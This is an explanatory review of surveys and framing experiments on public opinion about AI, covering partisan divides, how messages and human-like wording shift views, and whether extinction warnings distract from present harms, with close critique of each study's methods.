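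Even without a message from a party, people's politics may be connected to their other beliefs about AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, looked for such connections in a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead to each answer from the answers that help predict it, called its parents. The probability of a full set of answers is then a product with one term for each question:

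P(all answers) = P(answer 1 given its parents) × P(answer 2 given its parents) × …

A computer searched for the diagram that predicted the data best without using too many arrows, then repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey to see which arrows kept appearing.

The network grouped 42% of people as seeing AI mainly as a risk, 37% as seeing it mainly as an opportunity, and 21% as seeing it as both. One of the best predictors was whether people thought AI would make everyday life easier. Among those who strongly agreed, 68% saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 15% of those who strongly disagreed. Voting intention accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in whether people saw a risk or an opportunity. It accounted for 13% of the variation in support for legal requirements on AI. Among left-wing voters, 94% wanted such requirements, as did 88% of right-wing voters.

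Cremaschi and colleagues then built separate networks for people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity. Voting intention had a direct link to support for legal requirements in the risk network, but no direct link to support for regulation in the opportunity network. In the risk network, worries about jobs, loss of control, misuse, data and society formed a tight cluster, with job worries at its head. In the opportunity network, hopes about healthcare and daily life led to hopes about work and technology, and then to general optimism. Cremaschi and colleagues suggest that people who see AI as a risk think about it more ideologically and emotionally, while those who see an opportunity reason more like technocrats.

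That reading goes further than the data support. People who answered "both" appear in both networks and make up about a third of each, so these are not two separate camps. About 90% of the whole sample wanted legal requirements, and with so few dissenters, a link with voting is hard to detect. The researchers also did not allow arrows from opinions about AI to voting intention, so the diagram could not have shown people choosing a party for its AI policy. A survey taken at a single time cannot establish which belief came first. Left-wing voters might favour regulation of most industries, in which case we would learn little about AI from their answers.

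Answers may also correlate because they all express one general feeling. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Across the 71 statements, average ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the variation in how positively people viewed each one. The perceived likelihood of an outcome was not significantly related to how positively people viewed it. Someone who calls an AI application risky may therefore be expressing dislike of it more than making a forecast. But these are averages for each statement, and individuals' ratings may be much less closely related.

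### Threats to jobs and to human uniqueness

Identity can come from work as well as politics. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), who showed workers videos of AI performing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. The workers may have been protecting their professional identity, but they may equally have been protecting their wages or responding to new information about what AI can do. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, the political statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs, so concern for society seems to explain those results better.

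Worry about jobs differs by party in the United States. In February and March 2026, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Excluding people who said they were not working, the figures are about 48% and 31%. If Democrats more often hold jobs that AI can do, this gap would reflect their interests rather than party loyalty, but the survey does not report occupations, so it cannot show whether they do.

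AI may also threaten the belief that humans are special. The closest question in the German telephone survey was whether AI will produce content that nobody can tell from human work. Of those who strongly agreed, 50% strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, as did 44% of those who strongly disagreed but only 26% of people who gave either of the milder answers. If the loss of human uniqueness were driving this fear, the fear should rise steadily with agreement. Some people may just prefer the ends of any scale, and expecting AI to match human work is not the same as feeling diminished by it.

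### Has American opinion split by party since spring 2026?

A fixed link between conservatism and fear of technology cannot explain how the partisan gap in concern about AI has changed. In surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the gap had closed by June 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

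The best evidence on 2026 comes from the Annenberg center, which surveyed a panel in February and March and again in June and July. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the first.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | 7 → 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 |
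| Opposes new data centers in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 |

Both parties moved in the same direction on all three questions, and the gap between them did not grow on any. The margin of error for each party is roughly five or six points, so the slight narrowing may be due to chance.

Party was also a fairly poor predictor of what people expected from AI. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected a negative impact, compared with 29% of frequent users. That 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties, although people who dislike AI may avoid using it. On regulation, the parties differed by 22 points, and non-users and frequent users by only 8. Americans seem to resemble the Germans in the 2023 survey, since in both countries politics was more closely related to what people wanted government to do than to what they expected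 of AI.

Polls from the autumn are harder to compare with the spring because they asked different questions. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This is a large gap on a question about danger itself, but without a matching result from the spring we can't tell whether it is new. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters by an unnamed pollster, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. When a question about AI names Trump, people seem to answer based on their view of him.

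Some of the disagreement is about priorities. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters especially valued keeping a lead. People can agree on the danger and disagree about this trade-off without misreading any evidence.

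Trust has followed party lines more closely. A Pew survey in March 2025 found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes Democrats' greater doubts about the government as a reversal. Party loyalty could produce such a reversal when the presidency changes hands, but so could an honest judgement that the new administration has worse policies. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, citing an Axios Harris poll, that Republicans and Democrats also had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 and have since moved apart.

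Voters have not settled on which party handles AI better. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. The October poll in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) had Democrats slightly ahead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. If partisans were taking their view of AI from their leaders, the pattern would probably be clearer.

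Age may be a more important division for now. In *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, Park (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October. Views of AI had become more negative, and young adults drove the rise in concern about the environment and education.

### Comparisons that separate identity from information and interests

Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. Someone could check whether identity explains this gap as follows.

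1. Replace the question with one about facts. People can disagree about regulation because they want different things from government, so ask instead how often an AI system makes mistakes, or how many jobs it will replace. If the party gap disappears, the original disagreement was probably about values.

2. Compare people in similar circumstances. Match Democrats and Republicans by occupation, age, use of AI and distance from a planned data center. A gap that vanishes after matching points to interests or experience. The Annenberg figures already make one such explanation unlikely, because about a third of each party used AI often. If a gap remains, identity is still only one candidate, since the two groups may follow different news or start from different priors.

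3. Give both groups the same information, from a source that both trust. If their answers converge, they had mainly known different things. If they don't, the difference may lie in their priors or their motives, and this comparison cannot say which.

4. Change only the interest. Tell a random half of participants that they will receive a bonus if an AI company does well, then show everyone the same performance table. If the bonus affects only which policies people support, they are following their interests with open eyes. If it also makes them misread the table, the interest has distorted their reasoning, though it still need not involve identity.

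5. Change only the party cue. As in Little and Nunnari's study of ballot propositions, vary the order: tell everyone, truthfully, where their party stands on an AI system, but let a random half learn this before reading the performance table and the other half afterwards. Identity is at work if those who hear first misread the figures in their party's favour more often than those who hear later, and if the difference disappears when the table has neutral labels. To rule out guessing, ask participants to write down the two percentages before they choose.

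## Reading an experiment on how AI is framed

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different message and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large, they should start with similar politics, knowledge and feelings about AI, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the messages. But a report that a message "changed views of AI" can mean anything from a lasting change of mind to a slightly different survey answer. Five questions help to tell which.

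1. What did the researchers vary? Two messages may differ in a few words or in every fact they contain. If the facts differ, the result says little about how easily wording sways people.

2. What did the control group see? This is the group with which researchers compare the others. If it read nothing, the comparison gives the effect of the whole message. If it read a neutral text of similar length, the comparison comes closer to isolating what was special about the message. Without a control group, an experiment can show that two messages had different effects, but not which of them moved people.

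3. What did the researchers measure? Believing that AI is harmful, supporting a law against it and signing a petition are different things. It also matters whether people answered the same question before and after.

4. How large was the shift in points on the scale? A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, and in a big enough sample even a tiny difference can qualify. Dividing the shift by the length of the scale makes studies roughly comparable. Half a point on a scale from 0 to 4 is an eighth of its length.

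5. Did the shift last? Most researchers ask their questions within minutes of the message.

### An early test with one-sentence frames

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a "social progress" sentence, which said that some people say AI can make lives safer and better. A third group read the definition and a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that some say AI "could spell the end of humanity". A fourth group read the definition and both sentences. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

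Average support was 2.59 with the progress sentence, 2.50 in the control group, 2.41 with the Pandora's box sentence and 2.55 with both. The only significant difference was between the progress and Pandora's box groups, at 0.18 points, or 4.5% of the scale. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment cannot show whether the progress sentence raised support, the Pandora's box sentence lowered it, or both. A real effect of 0.09 points from either sentence could easily go undetected, because with nearly 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 0.12 points.

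Participants also saw different pictures, which had no clear effect alone but did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about Pandora's box and saw murderous machines from films. However, each of the 16 combinations had a small group, so the highest and lowest will differ somewhat by chance.

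Bingaman and colleagues suspected that their sentences were too short and general to have much effect. Later experiments have used longer texts with more specific claims.

### Facts about AI and the environment

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into a control group that saw no message and four groups that each read a paragraph. Two groups read a positive paragraph, which said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. The other two read a negative paragraph, which said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. One version of each paragraph cited a scientific source and the other a news article, but the type of source made little difference. The table gives the effects compared with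 the control group, on scales from −100 to +100.

| Question | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's impact on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Planned use of chatbots | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

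The effects on beliefs about the environment are large, at 10% and 15% of the scale. The effects on regulation are much smaller and less certain. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effects on regulation and tested only for that direction. If they had tested for both directions, the 5.4-point rise would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance. The fall in support for subsidies was significant only after they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and habits.

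The two texts differed in subject as well as tone: one was about buildings and the other mostly about chatbots and search engines. Both contained real estimates that many readers had probably not seen before. The positive text was about the technology that the subsidy would pay for, which may explain why it moved support for subsidies so much.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked readers what the text itself said about AI's impact. Average answers were above +70 for the positive text and below −70 for the negative one, while readers' own beliefs averaged about +29 and −21. Readers had understood the texts but only partly accepted them. Researchers call a question about the text itself a manipulation check, and its answers are easy to mistake for evidence that the text changed readers' beliefs. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*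 (2026) reports that people rated a positive article about factory robots more favourably than a negative one, and concludes that the framing shaped their views. These ratings were of the articles, so they don't show whether opinions of the robots changed. The paper then tests that separately.

### Definitions of AI and messages about bias

FrameWorks Institute published its tests in 2026 but ran the survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, when many people had little or no experience with chatbots. The results may not hold now that chatbots are widely used.

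In a pilot, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Answers became more accurate on average, and the FrameWorks Institute concluded that simply seeing such a definition improves understanding. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, and people may think harder when they answer the same questions a second time. The pilot therefore allows a comparison between the definitions but doesn't show how much reading any of them helped. FrameWorks also found that a definition alone did not seem to be enough to teach people that AI can be biased.

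The three main experiments, with 7,867 adults, had control groups that read no message. The other participants had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds. One message explained that AI results "echo" the biases of society. It raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75% compared with the control group, which was not significant. A version adding that AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised agreement by 6.5%, which was significant. The other effects in the published graphs are mostly between 3% and 7%.

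Some of these results may be due to chance. FrameWorks tested 32 messages on about five sets of questions, or around 160 comparisons with a control group. If no message had any effect, about eight comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold, and FrameWorks describes no correction for this in its published method. Some messages also came close to supplying the answer. People who agree that biased AI can harm racial minorities, just after reading that biased AI results harm Black communities, may only be repeating the message.

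The surveys also asked about support for policies, but none of the graphs behind the recommendations shows those results. The evidence that messages made people think of regulation comes mainly from interviews, which had no control group. Interviews and focus groups are also the main evidence that telling people AI is not conscious calms their fear of an AI takeover. FrameWorks treats that fear as a misconception, but the AI risk debate is partly about whether it is one. A message that reduces the fear therefore changes people's opinions without necessarily making them more accurate.

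### Human-like wording and a warning of doom

Critics of the AI industry often object to phrases such as "the model thinks" because they believe such wording makes people overrate the technology. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether the wording matters when the content stays the same. They built one reading packet from three articles about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and another from three articles about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each seven- or eight-page packet came in two versions, one with human-like descriptions of the systems and one with plain descriptions. In the human-like version, for example, readers saw a remark that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind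 them". A fifth, "doomsday" packet contained unedited extracts about catastrophic risks from AI.

The participants were Americans with no background in computer science, and they answered questions before and after reading. After the researchers dropped those who did badly on a comprehension test, 815 remained. Dropping people after they have read their packet can make the groups less alike. Each language-model packet started with 200 readers, and the analysis left out 38 who had the plain version and 25 who had the human-like one. It helps that the researchers compared how much each group's answers changed and not just where they ended up.

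The human-like wording made almost no difference. Both groups that read a language-model packet became 0.13 points more positive, on a five-point scale, about whether AI is good or bad for society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, by between about 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, and were inconclusive on the other.

These figures depend on how large the researchers assumed any effect would be. They assumed it would typically be about an eighth of the scale. When they halved that, the number of language-model measures favouring no effect by at least 3 to 1 fell from seven to two. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a moderate immediate effect of wording, but weaker evidence against a small one.

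Among the 97 people who read the doomsday packet, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The packet contained different information from the others, so readers were responding to its content as well as its presentation. These changes don't show whether such warnings displace other concerns.

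Hou and colleagues compared the doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' own earlier answers. This can mislead, as the questions about losing control of AI show. Before reading, participants said whether they agreed with one set of statements, for example that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they got a different set, for example that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The second set is harder to agree with, and average agreement fell in every group. Among doomsday readers it fell by 0.14 points, which could be misread as evidence that the warning slightly reassured them.

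The other four groups provide a better comparison, because the researchers assigned people to all five packets at random. Agreement in those groups fell by 0.55 points on average, so the doomsday readers ended up about 0.4 points more worried than a neutral packet would probably have left them. The same comparison strengthens the other results. Readers of the neutral packets became 0.10 points more positive about AI's effect on society and 0.18 points more confident in safety testing. Relative to those readers, the doomsday packet lowered both scores by about half a point. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences, which can be calculated from their published averages.

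### Surveys before and after an event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that questioned an audience before and after an event but had no comparison groups. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then had a longer conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and afterward the audience asked questions. The main survey question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies can proceed largely unimpeded.

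The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer moved up one range. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

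The audience chose to attend an evening talk about human extinction, so these results are limited evidence about other people. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording and timing, but people who already take a danger seriously may also respond differently to a talk about it.

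Without a control group, it is hard to say what caused the rise. People may give a different answer the second time because they have had an hour to think, or because they feel they should agree with the speaker. Hou's participants shifted a little even after reading neutral articles. Statistical tests made chance an unlikely explanation for the Harvard result, but they cannot rule out these other causes.

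Non-response is also a problem, because roughly half of the 180 or so people who attended are missing from the comparison. If the missing 91 did not change their minds, the average rise for the whole room was about 3 points instead of 6. If their estimates fell by 6 points on average, there was no overall rise. That could happen if people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey.

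Kestin and Soares also found that newcomers' estimates moved most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, none raised them and two lowered them. People who already know the arguments may have less to learn from hearing them again. But the groups were small, and the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which may have changed how much people thought they had known. The speaker was also one of the two people who reported the results, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

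The Munk Debate of June 2023 seemed to have the opposite effect. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About 67% of the audience supported the motion at the start. The opponents won because they gained votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports a swing toward them of 3%, the blog Global Nerdy reports 4%, and a figure of 6 points has also circulated.

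A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reports that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but the net change in support cannot show how many people did. In an audience of 1,000, support falls by three points if 30 supporters switch to the other side, or if 130 supporters switch and 100 opponents switch in the opposite direction.

Measured support for the motion could fall even if nobody changed their mind. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. If 670 people supported the motion and 330 opposed it, and all kept their views, but only 352 supporters and 198 opponents replied, support would appear to have dropped from 67% to 64%.

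A small swing against the majority would also be expected if both sides argued equally well. If a tenth of each side switched sides, support would fall from 67% to 63.6%, because the larger side had more people to lose.

The talk by a worried expert and the debate with sceptics differed in their audiences, speakers, questions and years, so comparing them cannot show whether such a talk alarms people or such a debate calms them. To test this, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a talk, a debate or a lecture on another subject, then ask them all the same questions that evening and again a month later.

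### Size, policy support and duration

The randomised experiments are easier to compare when each gap between two messages is a share of its scale.

| Messages compared | Outcome | Gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and Pandora's box (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | 0.18 of 4 | 4.5% |
| Positive and negative texts (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's impact on the environment | 49.9 of 200 | 25% |
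| Same texts | AI's impact on humanity | 12.3 of 200 | 6% |
| Same texts | Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | 21.7 of 200 | 11% |
| Same texts | Stricter environmental rules | 9.7 of 200 | 5% |
| Doomsday and neutral packets (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | 0.50 of 4 | 12.5% |
| Human-like and plain wording (same study) | AI's effect on society | 0.03 of 4 | Under 1% |

Later experiments produced much larger effects than Bingaman's, but mostly on the specific point the message addressed. When Brodeur and colleagues asked about AI's impact on humanity in general, the gap was 6%, close to the 4.5% that two single sentences produced in 2020. The later experiments also found clearer differences from a comparison group, so they can show that particular messages changed people's views. Changing only the wording seems to matter much less than changing the content, although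 only Hou's experiment tested this directly.

Policy support tends to move less than belief. Brodeur's texts shifted beliefs about the environment five times as far as they shifted support for regulation. These results can be consistent, since a person can decide that AI uses too much electricity and still doubt that new rules would help. Many people may also have made up their minds already, since the control group averaged about 42 in favour of regulation on the scale from −100 to +100. The pessimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment likewise raised concern about jobs more than it raised demand for intervention. The subsidy result is a partial exception, and suggests that a message can move support for a policy when both are about the same thing.

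There is very little evidence on how long these effects last. Bingaman, Brodeur, Hou, FrameWorks and the Harvard researchers all measured opinions soon after the message, and none reports a later follow-up. Battiston and colleagues followed up with some of their participants after about two months and found no lasting effect on policy preferences. None of the experiments tests what happens when people see the same message every week for years, which Hou and colleagues suggest could have effects that a single session misses. The experiments therefore can't show whether a decade of headlines has made the public too frightened of AI or too relaxed about it.

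## Testing whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Warnings like those in Hou and colleagues' doomsday packet can make readers more worried about AI. Critics have argued since 2023 that such worry leaves less attention for present harms. In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care about both. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

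### The claim and the quarrel behind it

The claim that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms assumes that attention is limited, so that attention to one risk leaves less for others. This is plainly true of time, since a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot also spend it on biased hiring software. It is less obviously true of worry, because someone who comes to fear one thing AI might do may also worry more about the others.

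"Distraction" also contains a judgement, because it means that attention has moved to something that deserves it less. An experiment can test only whether attention has moved.

The claim that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms gained much of its force from a dispute between two groups of researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. It gained more than 30,000 signatures, but many people who worked on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls the two sides "Ethics" and "Alignment", but warns that these are stereotypes and that many people fit neither. Ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. Alignment researchers try to make powerful AI systems act as people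 intend, and many of them fear human extinction.

Ethics researchers complained that the alignment side was better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in government, and that it had "hijacked" the conversation. Companies that now invest heavily in alignment had fired some ethics researchers for raising concerns. Some alignment researchers denied having more resources, complained that critics ridiculed them, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Both groups could gain or lose funding and status, so both had a motive to believe their own account.

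They also disagreed about how likely AI is to escape human control, and part of the dispute over distraction comes from this. Two people can agree about where attention went but disagree about whether it was wasted on this risk, if one thinks the chance is negligible and the other puts it at 20%.

Another version of the claim is that extinction talk helps AI companies attract investors and recruits by making their products sound powerful. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for a blunder or for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, although prominent figures had given similar estimates for years.

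*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms into steps and questions each one. Investment and extinction warnings grew together, but ChatGPT could have caused both increases. Even if the warnings brought in money, that would not show that people paid less attention to present harms. According to the paper, warnings could still distract if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current problems.

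### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

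Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

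Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The main ratings covered AI's capability to cause each outcome, the outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so the last column uses their figures adjusted for the number of tests.

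| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
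| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, by 6% or 7% of the five-point scale. In the lower seven rows, which cover present harms, six effects are positive and the only clear one is an increase. Most should have been negative if the headlines had drawn attention away from those harms.

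The exception is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms. Biased software may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely there, though a small one is possible. The experiments also differed in that people in the second rated one statement of each kind and those in the third rated them all. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

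The answer also depends on whether one looks at the level of concern about present harms or their share of total concern. In the first experiment, belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe rose by 0.28 points and the same rating for present harms rose by 0.18, so the lead of present harms shrank by 0.1 points. Present harms still scored higher on capability and likelihood. Surprisingly, the two kinds of risk scored about the same on impact, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some participants may have rated the impact of catastrophe lower because they doubted it would happen.

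People who rate each risk separately do not have to choose between them, because they can give every risk a nine. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition, but their published test of distraction uses only the three ratings. Participants also read only one set of headlines, once, so the experiment does not measure the effect of reading such headlines for years.

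A larger gap in the experiments is that they don't test legislators, funders and editors, who do have fixed hours, budgets and pages. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out this gap, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Someone could test that argument by counting hearings, grants and front pages, but would have to decide what counts as crowding out. Suppose a legislature used to hold two hearings a year on AI, both about present harms, and now holds ten, five about present harms and five about extinction. Present harms get more hearings than before, but a smaller share of the total.

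### Whether extinction warnings hold attention at all

Some people who fear extinction have the opposite worry, that the public hears the warnings and does nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead, and use the resulting support to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and advise campaigns, so they have an interest in showing that campaigns need a new message. But they also believe the extinction risk is real, and would presumably have been glad to find that people respond to warnings about it.

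Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their evidence comes from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results count somewhat against the first barrier, since people who read about a threat to humanity came to think it more possible. A simpler explanation is that many people may ignore the danger because they think extinction is improbable.

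A June 2025 survey questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI itself below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

To find likely supporters, the researchers asked fifteen questions, each with a slider between two opposing statements. A computer combined answers that tended to go together into a few indices, then looked for clusters of people with similar scores. It worked out each person's place as follows:

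chance of belonging to a group = (size of group × fit to group) ÷ (sum of the same product for all groups)

Each person was then assigned to the most probable of twenty groups. This makes the groups look more distinct than they are, because someone with a 30% chance of belonging to one and a 25% chance of belonging to another counts fully in the first. The paper focuses on two groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, are older and better off, and worry more about society than about themselves.

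Trippenbach and colleagues call both groups especially receptive to messages about everyday harms, but they do not break down the reported results of their message test by these groups. They did find that both groups worry about such harms and often vote, protest or sign petitions, though they had picked the groups partly for those political habits.

That test, in October 2025, used a separate sample of 1,063 Americans and eighteen messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered fifteen questions, each time choosing from four messages the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. The jobs theme ranked first and children second, while extinction had the lowest average. In the detailed results, extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes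 it as the weakest theme in every group.

This kind of test ranks messages without showing whether any of them works. The ranking would be the same if the jobs messages persuaded 10% of people to sign and the extinction messages 9%, or if the figures were 1% and 0.1%. People also had to predict their own behaviour, which they may do badly. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, often seeing retraining as their own responsibility. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about jobs likewise raised concern without making people more willing to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health.

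Google search data adds a little evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after well-publicised warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, at the same time as news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues note that search data is volatile and may not predict lasting involvement.

### Belief, worry, salience and action

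Polls can seem to show that the public is terrified of AI or indifferent to it, depending on whether they measure belief, worry, salience or action. Belief is how likely people think an outcome is, and worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among their concerns. Action is what they do about it.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how likely they thought human extinction from AI was and how much they worried about AI in daily life. It estimated that 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. But 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about negative effects of any kind from AI. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

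That 4% is now out of date. In August 2026, 34% of Americans surveyed by the Existential Risk Observatory included AI when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Naming three causes gives AI more chances than picking one, so comparing this figure with the 4% would overstate the growth. In the Observatory's own surveys, the figure rose from 12% in April 2023, the month of the Rethink Priorities poll, to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

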